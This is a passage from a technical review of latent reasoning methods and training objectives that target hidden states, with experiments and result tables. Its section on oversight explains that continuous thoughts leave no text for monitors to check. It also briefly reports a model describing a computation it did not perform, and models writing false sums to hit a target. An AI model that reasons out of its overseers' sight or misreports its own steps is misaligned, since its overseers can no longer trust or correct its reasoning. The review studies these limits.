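To see how the thoughts affect one another, the researchers changed one and measured how the model's predictions shifted after each later thought. In written reasoning, a step mostly affects the next step. The effects of continuous thoughts often skipped steps, and in Coconut an early thought frequently had its largest effect on the last, so the thoughts do not seem to form a chain in which each one mainly affects the next.

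Another experiment used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts. The model's probabilities strongly favored one answer from the first thought, but a separate readout of the hidden states showed support for both answers until the last thought. Because the two measurements differ on when the model settles on an answer, the experiment only weakly supports the claim that a thought holds several options.

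### A chess model that ignores what it thinks

In *The Weight of Silence* (July 2026), independent researcher Kshirsagar tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its continuous thoughts. Kshirsagar first trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions, each with a good move and a five-part written explanation, then used Coconut's staged method to replace the first two parts with four continuous thoughts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for legal moves and, among those, for good ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none.

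Kshirsagar replaced or removed the thoughts in five ways, before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the share of legal moves with the share for the real thoughts:

| In place of the four thoughts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The real thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
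| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The result for real thoughts is 58% rather than 61% because of small numerical differences between runs. Random vectors did as well as real thoughts, so the improvement must come from the weights and not from what the thoughts contain. Kshirsagar suggests that latent reasoning mainly helps by shaping the weights during training.

The evidence is convincing for this model but less informative about latent reasoning in general, because the model still wrote three parts of its explanation before each move and could have done its reasoning there. The model also may not have been reasoning much about chess, since it found the best move in only 9% or 10% of positions, about as often as random legal moves would.

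The last row also raises a doubt about the experiment by Li and colleagues. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the chess model had processed, and it did far more damage than random vectors. When Li and colleagues set a thought to zero, some answers may likewise have changed because the input was unfamiliar rather than because a reasoning step was lost.

### Evidence from arithmetic

The best evidence that models can do some of their reasoning in continuous thoughts comes from arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on two problems with different answers and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. On maths problems, copying all the continuous thoughts in Coconut or CODI restored the first problem's output better than copying the hidden states at the question. The thoughts for maths must therefore contain information specific to the problem that the model uses. On logic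 puzzles, copying the thoughts had no effect.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues located some of that information in a small CODI model solving three-step problems. They used the logit lens, probes and patching to find the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of the model's six thoughts. A follow-up post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, also found signs of computation at these two thoughts.

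CODI does not always work through a problem step by step. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained small models on calculations that repeat the same kind of operation. The thoughts mostly held the last one or two intermediate values, and allowing up to 20 thoughts did not reliably produce longer calculations. CODI did well when the early steps hardly affected the answer and could be skipped, but it failed when it could not skip them.

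Together, the tests suggest that continuous thoughts matter when a task needs serial computation and training hasn't given the model an easier way to reach the answer. So far, they have saved time more reliably than they have improved reasoning.

### The cost to oversight

A written chain of thought lets a person or another model check for mistakes and for signs of harmful intentions. The record is imperfect. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a 1 when its circuits had not. But a model that reasons in continuous thoughts leaves no text to check. Deng and colleagues acknowledged this drawback in 2023. They could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps before the last training stage, but not after it, when accuracy was much higher.

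Current tools can recover much of the reasoning in small models that do arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten words closest to each thought and searched them for a complete correct solution in which every number appears before the results that depend on it. When the model had answered correctly, they found one in up to 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the search. As a control, they ran the same search for solutions to other problems. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can reconstruct the written steps from the thoughts. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that SIM-CoT's decoder can translate thoughts while the model is running.

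However, readable numbers do not guarantee that the model calculates with them. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results more often in the model with pause tokens than in CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also developed a method that does not need a known solution. It infers possible steps from the thoughts, changes the question and checks whether the thoughts change as expected from those steps. The method produced a verified solution for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. This seriously limits its use for oversight, because an overseer most needs to understand the wrong answers.

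Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case, since each step is a number and the researcher knows which numbers to expect. Nobody knows in the same way which steps to expect in a plan to deceive someone. Tools that describe hidden states in free text, such as natural language autoencoders, might help, but their descriptions often get details wrong.

Some people expect latent reasoning to make oversight easier. The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that written reasoning will become unreliable as models grow, and that a vector holding a whole thought should be easier to interpret than the hidden states behind many separate words. The results on arithmetic give this view some support. But if a model keeps only the last one or two intermediate values, as CODI often did, even a perfect tool could not read the earlier steps from its latent thoughts.

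## Training models to predict concepts or future hidden states

Coconut and CODI replace written reasoning with hidden states. Other methods leave the text alone and give the model something extra to predict. Their losses all have roughly the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary next-token loss, the second measures how badly the model predicts a hidden state or a concept from one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

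These methods test two premises fairly directly. The first is that next-token prediction leaves a model's concepts weaker than they could be. The second is that training with latent targets produces a better model than training on tokens alone with the same data and computation. The second premise is hard to test fairly because most of the methods also add layers, token positions or a second model, any of which could improve a language model without the new target.

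### Concepts from a smaller model

Tack and colleagues call their method CoCoMix, short for Continuous Concept Mixing. It makes the most direct use of interpretability research, because its targets come from a sparse autoencoder for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For each token in the training text, the method has four steps:

1. GPT-2 reads the text so far, and the autoencoder rewrites its hidden state as a list of dictionary entries.
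2. An attribution score estimates how much each entry affects GPT-2's prediction of the real next token. The score is the entry's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The highest-scoring entries become the labels.
3. The new model predicts these labels from its own hidden state at the same position.
4. A learned matrix compresses the model's strongest predictions into one vector. The model inserts this vector after the token's hidden state, as an extra position for the remaining layers to read.

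At the end of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the labels might include an entry for spiders, because it affects the probability of "eight". (As printed, the formula ranks highest the active entries that make the real next token less likely, which may be a slip in the sign.) If $I$ is the set of $K$ labels and $z_i$ is the new model's score for entry $i$, the concept loss is

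$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in I}\log\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

This is the next-token loss with dictionary entries in place of words.

The researchers widened the baseline models to give them as many active parameters. They also tried distillation, in which a model learns to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities as well as the text. This checks whether any help from GPT-2 would do. After 20 billion tokens of training, the average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was:

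| Parameters | Next-token prediction | Distillation from GPT-2 | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

Most of the one-point average gain in the last row comes from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. CoCoMix scored 53.0% on it, while the baseline scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. The average gain on the other four tests was half a point. Perplexity is a steadier measure because it averages over many tokens. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. CoCoMix lowered perplexity from 14.3 to 13.9 on text like the training data.

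In a longer run of 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched the baseline's performance with 21.5% fewer tokens. This may not reduce total computation, because the extra vectors double the number of positions in every layer after the insertion. The added computation cancels the reduction if those layers account for more than roughly 27% of the network's computation, since 0.785 × 1.27 is about 1.

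Extra positions alone do not explain the gain. In the smallest model, CoCoMix did better than inserting a pause token at the same layer after every token, which uses slightly more computation. Both parts of the method also seem necessary. Adding the concept loss alone lowered perplexity only modestly, and inserting the vector alone had little effect.

The researchers also found that choosing concept labels by attribution instead of by activation improved data efficiency by 17.5%. The model did worse when it had to predict GPT-2's entire hidden state instead of selected concepts, whichever of three distance measures they used. They suspect that the full state contains too much noise. This result is evidence against the simplest version of the proposal, which uses hidden states themselves as targets, but it comes only from a 69-million-parameter model learning from another model's states.

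### Concepts from the model's own hidden states

CoCoMix needs a trained model and an autoencoder before training can start. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its model, ConceptLM, averages its hidden states over each group of four tokens to form a concept. A few extra layers use the concepts so far to predict the next one. The model then adds this prediction to the hidden states of later tokens, as a hint about what is coming.

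To stop the extra layers from outputting arbitrary vectors, the method makes them choose from a learned vocabulary. It cuts each concept vector $c_m$ into segments and learns a codebook, a short list of typical vectors, for each segment. The extra layers give every codebook entry a weight, and the weighted sums together form the prediction $\hat c_m$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \alpha\,\lVert \hat c_m - c_m\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{codebook}},$$

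where the last term keeps the codebooks close to the concepts the model actually produces. The codebooks are small but allow a huge number of combinations. A later version has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each, which gives about 10⁶⁷.

The idea comes mostly from work on images and video, where models that predict abstract representations have done well. "Concept" is a loose term here, because tokens are grouped in fours regardless of where a phrase begins or ends. In the GPT-2 versions, the concept layers also come before the first ordinary layer, so each concept is little more than an average of four token embeddings. By contrast, studies of trained models find abstract concepts mainly in the middle layers.

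The GPT-2 version with 1.5 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 45.1% on nine tests, compared with 43.5% for an ordinary model with two extra layers to match its size. ContextLM, an earlier model with a similar two-level design but no explicit concept prediction, scored 45.0%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from the design rather than from concept prediction.

Removing the losses one at a time from a smaller model points the same way:

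| Losses, with the same architecture | Average accuracy | Perplexity on text like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 39.6% | 12.64 |
| Next token and codebook | 39.8% | 12.62 |
| Next token and concept | 39.5% | 13.21 |
| All three | 40.3% | 12.64 |

The full loss raised accuracy by 0.7 points and left perplexity unchanged. The concept loss without the codebook loss made perplexity worse.

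Liu and colleagues also added concept layers to Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6% on four tests. After the same additional training, the model with two extra ordinary layers scored 47.2% and the unmodified model scored 47.5%. The paper reports the 0.4-point gain over the model with extra layers, but the gain over the unmodified model is only 0.1 points. Training with concept layers took 71 hours, compared with 80 for the extra ordinary layers, because concept layers process a sequence a quarter as long.

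### A test on 5.73 trillion tokens

The Intern-NCP Team (2026), in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, scaled this design up to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens, which they describe as the largest demonstration of a latent-space language model so far. They started with the architecture of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and put eight concept layers between its lower 16 and upper 16 layers. The concepts are averages of hidden states from halfway up the ordinary layers, which makes them more plausible as concepts than ConceptLM's. The team also added connections that let each layer use the outputs of many earlier layers.

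The new model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B after 51.3% of the tokens. At the end of this stage, it averaged 49.0 on a large set of tests, compared with 46.6 for OLMo-3-7B, and solved 45.3% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 39.3%. A second stage of training on 100 billion more selected tokens reduced its average lead from 2.45 points to 0.59. The new model was then slightly worse on code, including a drop of 3.7 points on the programming test HumanEval.

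The new model has about a quarter more parameters than OLMo-3-7B, so comparing the two does not show how much the latent objective helped by itself. The team also trained most of the weights with Muon, a newer optimiser than the usual AdamW, which may account for some of the gap. For a fairer comparison, they trained six versions with the same recipe on the first 200 billion tokens. The new model clearly beat an ordinary 34-layer model that used the same amount of computation. It did not quite match an ordinary 40-layer model with the same number of parameters, but it used only 85% as much computation. So the concept layers add parameters with less computation than ordinary layers need. The loss fell when the team added the concept layers, again when they added the extra connections, and again when they added the concept loss.

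In a smaller experiment with about 1 billion parameters, the extra connections alone lowered the loss by 0.032 and added almost no computation. In another with about 3 billion, the Intern-NCP Team gave the ordinary model the same connections. Compared with that model, the concept layers and concept loss together lowered the average loss by 0.0098 with slightly less computation. Training the ordinary model to also predict the token after next lowered its average loss by 0.0065 but took 15.6% more computation. A gain of 0.0098 is real progress for a language model, but it is much smaller than the headline gap of 0.091 and still combines the effects of the new layers and the new objective.

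### Two views of the same content

A concept should stay the same when its wording changes. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) turns this idea into a training target. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design LeCun has long advocated for use with images and video. A JEPA model receives two views of the same thing, such as photographs of a building at different times of day, and learns to predict the representation of one from the other.

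For text, the researchers use pairs such as a description in English and the matching code. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\text{Pred}(h_{\text{text}}),\,h_{\text{code}})\big),$$

where each $h$ is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of one view. The predictor is the language model itself, which processes up to four special tokens after the description before it outputs its guess. An attention mask hides each view from the other so that the model cannot copy. This takes a second pass through the network in training but adds nothing to the cost of using the model afterwards.

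In the main test, Llama 3.2 1B translates descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Accuracy was 52% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the extra target. The next-token loss was almost the same in both runs, and ordinary fine-tuning did not bring the hidden states of a description and its regular expression any closer together, so the extra target changed something that next-token prediction had not. The method also helped on three other datasets and in three other model families. However, the researchers tried 20 combinations of the method's settings after choosing a learning rate for the baseline, which gave the method more chances to succeed.

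The regular-expression test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the dataset's expression exactly. Some expressions in the dataset end in `.*` and others in `.*.*`, although both endings match the same strings. In a follow-up, the same researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning got only about 30% of each kind right, while LLM-JEPA got 69% of those ending in `.*` and 32% of those ending in `.*.*`. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reproducing the dataset's notation rather than from understanding the descriptions.

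Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, found that close alignment between the hidden states of a description and its code doesn't ensure a correct answer. LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes on examples where the two had a cosine similarity close to 1, and it began to fail on some examples it had previously got right. Adding a memory that replays earlier training examples raised accuracy from 69% to 84% with the same total computation, while slightly lowering the similarity. Applying the extra loss to current examples, without the memory, gave 81%. On this dataset, fairly simple changes to the training schedule therefore matter about as much as the latent target does.

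The main limitation of LLM-JEPA is that it needs paired text, and most text does not come in pairs. LLM-JEPA did pretrain a model on groups of five paraphrases, which slightly improved the model's later performance on film and restaurant reviews, but there is no trillion-token dataset of paraphrases for pretraining at scale.

### Straightening the path

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, dropped the need for pairs. They hypothesise that the hidden states of an error-free text move along a nearly straight line, and that sideways movement is noise. During fine-tuning they pick three positions $s<r<t$ at random in one text and add the loss

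$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STP}} = 1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s),$$

again with final-layer states. If the states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the two steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71 and the loss is 0.29. A perfectly straight path has a loss of 0, and a path that doubles back has a loss of 2.

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the loss was about 1.4. Three unrelated states of equal length in a high-dimensional space would give about 1.5, because the middle state is added in the first step and subtracted in the second. The states of an ordinary model are therefore far from a straight line by this measure. The hypothesis may still describe a useful goal for training, but researchers have not observed it in existing models.

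With the extra loss, Llama 3.2 1B needed only a sixteenth of the regular-expression data to match ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The experiment fine-tuned the model on one small artificial dataset, with proportionally more passes over the data when there was less of it. The scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its training data mainly describe pretraining on varied text, so Huang and colleagues go too far in presenting the result as a violation of those laws.

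Later work found that hidden states can become more predictable without making the model more accurate. In *Semantic Step Prediction*, Yuan (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with the same loss, applied at the boundaries between written reasoning steps. Extending a straight line from the last two steps then predicted the next step's hidden state with an error 168 times smaller than in the original model. But the model solved 963 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the same number as with ordinary fine-tuning. The smoothness of a solution's path through the hidden states also did not predict whether its steps were correct.

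When positions were chosen at random, as in the original method, accuracy fell to 66.9%, below the model's 68.8% before fine-tuning. But Yuan gave the extra loss a weight of 1, while Huang and colleagues had found that 0.005 worked best on the same maths problems, so the drop may only show that the weight was too high.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, designed NextLat to make a transformer summarise the past in a belief state, which next-token prediction does not guarantee. The method adds a small network that receives the final-layer hidden state $h_t$ and the real next token $x_{t+1}$ and predicts the next final-layer state:

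$$\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1\,\text{SmoothL1}\big(\text{sg}[h_{t+1}],\,\hat h_{t+1}\big) + \lambda_2\,\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

SmoothL1 is a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones. With sg, the training algorithm treats the real next state as fixed, so it improves the prediction instead of making the target easier to predict. The last term compares the token probabilities computed from the real and predicted states. The small network can also predict several steps ahead by taking its own prediction as its next input. The horizon is the number of steps it predicts ahead during training.

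The proof that this produces belief states assumes that the model has learned both tasks perfectly:

1. From $h_t$, the model can compute the correct probabilities for the next token.
2. Given any such token, the small network can compute $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$.
3. From $h_{t+1}$, the model can compute the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the text.

$h_t$ must therefore already contain everything needed to predict the whole future. In the three-bit sequences where an ordinary model can discard the first bit, the final state after the second bit must reflect whether the first two bits differ. The small network has to predict that state from the second bit and the previous state, which it can do only if the previous state still contains the first bit.

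This argument depends on both parts of the loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that if the hidden states collapsed, only the token loss would reveal it.

### Maps, sums and paths

Teoh and colleagues first tested NextLat on the random taxi routes through Manhattan, with a horizon of eight. They compared it with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, in which extra layers predict several later tokens directly:

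| | Next token | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes with random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Effective dimensions of the hidden states | 160 | 58 | 53 |

NextLat has the best compression score, but multi-token prediction comes close on the other measures without a latent target. More training also helped a great deal. The ordinary model trained on the routes six times here but only once in the original study, where its compression score was 0.50.

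The last row is harder to interpret. The researchers take fewer dimensions as a sign of a better internal map. But Beckmann and colleagues attributed the ordinary model's mistakes partly to overlap between its directions for different intersections, and using fewer dimensions might increase that overlap. NextLat still made fewer mistakes, so the number of dimensions may matter less than keeping consistent track of the location.

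Countdown requires more planning. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For 90, 8, 20 and 50 with a target of 24, one solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Ordinary training solved 33.1% of new problems. The other methods' results depended on the horizon:

| Horizon | Multi-token prediction | NextLat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 57.6% |
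| 8 | 57.3% | 58.7% |

NextLat gets most of its benefit from predicting a single step ahead. That fits the argument that each hidden state carries information about the next one, and so indirectly about the rest. But with a horizon of eight, multi-token prediction performs nearly as well. On this task, predicting far enough ahead seems to matter more than whether the model predicts tokens or hidden states. Most of the models' errors were in the last equation, where a model that had made a mistake earlier wrote a false sum to reach the target number.

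NextLat has a clearer advantage on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one central point and the model must write the path to a given end point. Only the first step requires planning. As in Hanna and Ameisen's example of "an accountant", ordinary training shows the model the correct first step before it predicts the second. The model can then copy the later steps from the list of connections, so it rarely has to learn the difficult first step. Unlike any of the token-based methods, NextLat solved close to 100% of puzzles at all three sizes, the largest of which had seven paths of seven points.

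In a side experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer to track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of 12 tokens. It failed on sequences of 36, as theory predicts for such a shallow network. But when the small network trained to predict the transformer's hidden states took over after the first token, it was over 95% accurate on the longer sequences. The small network had learned a rule for updating the state that the transformer could not apply for that many tokens.

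### Results on ordinary text

For a test on ordinary language, Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text:

| | Perplexity on similar text | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 10.52 | 58.82% |
| NextLat, horizon 1 | 10.83 | 58.79% |
| NextLat, horizon 2 | 10.88 | 59.21% |

A horizon of 1 is enough for the proof about belief states and gave a large gain on Countdown, but it gave no gain here. A horizon of 2 raised accuracy by 0.39 points, with gains on five tests and losses on three. Both versions were slightly worse at predicting the next token. The researchers call the improvement modest and inconsistent.

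The contrast with the puzzles has at least two causes. Researchers chose Countdown and the path puzzle because next-token prediction does badly on them, which left a lot of room for improvement. Ordinary text also seldom depends on one early choice that can't be inferred from the words that follow.

The tests also differ in how well they measure planning. A Countdown solution is wrong if any step is wrong, so better planning readily raises the score. The language tests mostly involve picking an ending or an option, which takes little planning. A model could therefore have become better at writing a long argument while its average score barely changed. NCP-ArchPreview gained six points on grade-school maths, where a model has to write a whole solution. This is consistent with better planning, although the model's extra parameters could also explain the gain. The small differences on multiple-choice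 tests so far are good evidence that latent objectives do not greatly improve general knowledge in models of this size, but much weaker evidence about whether they improve planning.

Some evidence suggests that NextLat changes what the hidden states contain even when accuracy stays the same. On simple children's stories, probes on its hidden states predicted words up to 20 tokens ahead better than probes on any of the other models. NextLat did not make next-token prediction worse on these stories, whereas multi-token prediction clearly did.

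The largest practical benefit on ordinary text is faster generation. NextLat's small network drafts several tokens, each from a predicted hidden state, and the full model then checks the whole draft in one pass. This made generation up to 3.3 times faster than writing one token at a time. With a horizon of 2, the full model accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens per check on Wikipedia text, more than twice as many as the small network was trained to predict. Multi-token prediction with the same horizon was 1.7 to 1.75 times faster than normal generation. Training with a horizon of 2 was about 10% slower than ordinary training. NCP-ArchPreview showed a similar but much smaller benefit, with its predicted concepts lengthening the accepted drafts of a separate drafting model by 4%.

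### Use in large models

None of these papers reports a latent objective in a widely used commercial model. NCP-ArchPreview comes closest in scale, and its weights are public, but its developers present it as a preview of an architecture and have not yet trained it on long documents. DeepSeek V3, which is widely used, has a related extra training objective, but it predicts the token after next, so its target is still text. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, and some may already use latent targets without disclosing it.

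Training models this way still poses several unsolved problems. Teoh and colleagues expect larger models to need a more powerful network for predicting hidden states. They also report that the latent loss sometimes rose during training and behaved differently with different optimisers. The Intern-NCP Team found that a lower training loss did not always mean a better model. It tried three versions of its second training stage, and each had a lower final loss than the one before but did worse on the tests, probably because the training text differed too much from what the tests measure.

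## Whether the evidence supports training on hidden states

Models trained only to predict tokens hold concepts and intermediate results in their hidden states. Tack and colleagues conclude from this that a model should learn such concepts directly, instead of slowly extracting them from text. A sceptic can reply that models already learn these concepts from next-token prediction alone, so there is no need to change it.

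Neither conclusion follows from the evidence alone. Finding a representation of "spider" in a trained model's hidden states doesn't show whether making it clearer would improve the model's answers. Better evidence comes from studying how concepts form during training and what goes wrong when models are trained directly on their hidden states.

### The case for leaving the objective alone

Next-token prediction already has the form of a latent objective, as Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. If $h$ is the final-layer hidden state and $w_v$ is the row of the output matrix for token $v$, the loss on the real next token $y$ is

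$$-\log P(y) = -\,h\cdot w_y + \log\sum_v e^{h\cdot w_v}.$$

The first term rewards a hidden state that points towards the vector of the real next token. The second guards against collapse. In the spider example, "eight", "six" and "four" have scores of 4, 2 and 1. When the answer is "eight", the two terms are −4 and 4.17, so the loss is 0.17. If all three words had the same vector, their scores would be equal and the loss would be log 3, or 1.10, for every text. This objective therefore discourages identical vectors, whereas a plain latent objective rewards them.

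This is weaker support for the sceptic's view than it seems, because a token's vector is the same in every context. The word "bank" has the same target vector in a story about a river as in one about a loan. The loss also includes no target for the abstract concepts in the middle layers.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, next-token prediction can identify the hidden concepts behind a text, which gives a theoretical reason to expect language models to encode concepts. The proof covers only the last layer. It also assumes that the probabilities of the concepts change slowly from one token to another, which is hard to check in practice, according to the paper.

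Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for the effect in real training runs. They used 19 saved copies each of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained probes for 12 properties, such as a word's part of speech, its frequency and the type of thing a name refers to. Then they calculated the gradient of the next-token loss, which shows how small changes to a hidden state would alter the loss, and measured how much of it lay along each probe's directions:

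$$\text{engagement} = \log_2\frac{\text{share of the squared gradient along the probe's directions}}{\text{share of all dimensions that these directions take up}}.$$

Their measure, Concept Energy, is the real probe's engagement minus that of a control probe trained on random labels. Suppose each probe's directions take up 1% of the dimensions. If the real probe's directions receive 4% of the squared gradient and the control's receive 2%, their engagements are 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy is 1. A positive value means the loss is especially sensitive to the concept.

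From step 64 onward, Concept Energy was positive in 90% of measurements on the larger model and 87% on the smaller one. Its first clear peak came before the probe's fastest improvement for 9 of the 12 properties in the larger model and 11 in the smaller. In the larger model, Concept Energy for properties such as part of speech mostly peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. This suggests that next-token prediction depends on such properties from very early in training, which supports the sceptic's view.

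However, the order of events depends on how one dates them. When Wang and colleagues dated Concept Energy by when half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. These properties are also mostly grammatical or statistical, so they provide little evidence about reasoning steps. The researchers also warn that high Concept Energy is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

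Concept Energy often fell after its first peak while the probes stayed accurate, and in about 45% of cases it peaked more than once. Supporters of latent objectives could argue that the loss stops improving a concept too early, while sceptics could argue that the concept was good enough by then. The gradient measures only how sensitive the loss is at that moment, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

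### The case for supervising concepts directly

Balestriero and LeCun argue for changing the training objective. A next-token predictor learns from pairs made of the start of a text and its continuation, which share an author's wording and style as well as a subject. Two independent descriptions of the same scene share little except the scene, so training on such pairs should produce representations that depend more on meaning.

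They tested this by training small text encoders on captions of photographs and comparing them with a separately trained image model. For each caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to the text encoder, and checked how many of the matching photographs were among the ten most similar according to the image model:

| Training on the captions | Overlap with the image model |
|---|---|
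| Latent loss, different captions of one photograph | 6.2% |
| Latent loss, masked parts of one caption | 4.7% |
| Next-token prediction | 4.2% |
| Next-token prediction, two captions of one photograph together | 4.3% |
| Chance | 1.0% |

Most of the gain required both the latent loss and paired captions. The latent loss on single captions did only slightly better than next-token prediction, and pairing the captions hardly helped next-token prediction. On a much larger collection of texts about web images, next-token prediction needed 900 million samples to reach roughly the overlap that the latent loss reached with 21.6 million, about 42 times as many. This is good evidence that token prediction can be a slow way to learn what different wordings have in common.

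It is weaker evidence about language models in general. Agreement with an image model does not show that a model can write or reason well, and these encoders cannot write at all. The method also needs several descriptions of each scene. For the web images, two of the three descriptions came from a captioning model built on Llama 3, which had itself learned language by predicting tokens.

### Averaging and collapse

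Hidden states are also risky targets. Suppose that a text begins "The review was" and that the next word is equally likely to be "positive" or "negative". A token predictor can give each word a probability of 50%, which is exactly right. A model that has to predict a hidden state must choose a single point. If the state for "positive" is (1, 0) and the state for "negative" is (−1, 0), its options include:

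| Prediction | Squared error if "positive" | Squared error if "negative" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best guess is (0, 0), which represents neither a good review nor a bad one. If training can also change the targets, it can lower the loss more easily by moving the two states closer together. Moving them to (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) cuts the average squared error to 0.01, and merging them cuts it to zero. The loss then favors hidden states that don't distinguish a good review from a bad one.

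For a target $z$ whose average in a given context is $\bar z$, and a prediction $g$, the expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g - z\rVert^2 = \lVert g-\bar z\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert z-\bar z\rVert^2 .$$

A better predictor can reduce only the first part. The second part depends on how far apart the possible targets are, so the model can reduce it only by moving the targets closer together.

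Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that this is why latent prediction has worked better for images than for text. The pixels around a missing patch usually narrow down what belongs there, while a missing word often has several good replacements. To test this, they trained one network on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 English sentences, using the same latent objective and training schedule. Each network received an input with parts masked and was trained to predict the hidden states that a slowly updated copy of itself computed for those parts, with no token or pixel loss.

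The image network trained steadily, but the text network became unstable at step 9,340, after which its hidden states became almost identical for different sentences. Their effective rank, roughly the number of directions they used, fell from about 4.7 to 1.57 on held-out text. Five more runs on different sentences also collapsed. In a separate comparison with 3 million sentences, a text network of this kind did no better than guessing, scoring 50% on judging whether film reviews were positive and 33% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an encoder trained to predict masked tokens, scored 82% and 60%.

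Results from BYOL, another latent method, support the ambiguity explanation. BYOL scored 50% on film reviews when both versions of a sentence had words masked, but 62% when one version was complete and the other had some words replaced. In the second case, the model has fewer missing words to guess.

The evidence for a basic difference between images and text is less clear. Dinh and Vo found that the possible targets varied about twice as much for text as for images just before the collapse. But they produced the alternatives for text by filling in different words, and those for images mostly by adding noise to the same picture. Changing what the missing patch showed would have been a fairer comparison. They also did not tune the training for text. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders without token loss, and most did not collapse. A few collapsed until the researchers limited the size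 of each training update. Their objective compares summaries of whole captions, though, which leaves less to guess than predicting a missing word.

### Keeping the alternatives apart

Balestriero and LeCun prevent collapse with SIGReg, an extra loss that pushes the hidden states of different inputs to spread out evenly in all directions. Dinh and Vo point out that this would stop the states for "positive" and "negative" from merging, but the best prediction would still be halfway between them. They expect a text network with this extra loss to avoid collapse but still perform well below BERT, though they have not tested this.

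A second remedy is to keep the token loss, as LLM-JEPA does. When its developers trained with the latent loss alone, the model scored 0% on their regular-expression test. A model never trained to write regular expressions should fail to write them even if its hidden states are good, so the result is only weak support for Dinh and Vo's theory, though they cite it as support.

A token loss prevents total collapse, but it doesn't ensure that the latent loss adds anything useful. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained one small encoder to predict masked tokens and another to predict both masked tokens and hidden states. With the latent loss, probes for word-level information were 5 to 9 points less accurate under one way of combining the tokens. Probes for meaning scored about the same, and accuracy on standard language tests was similar overall. Both models trained only briefly,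 so longer training might give a different result.

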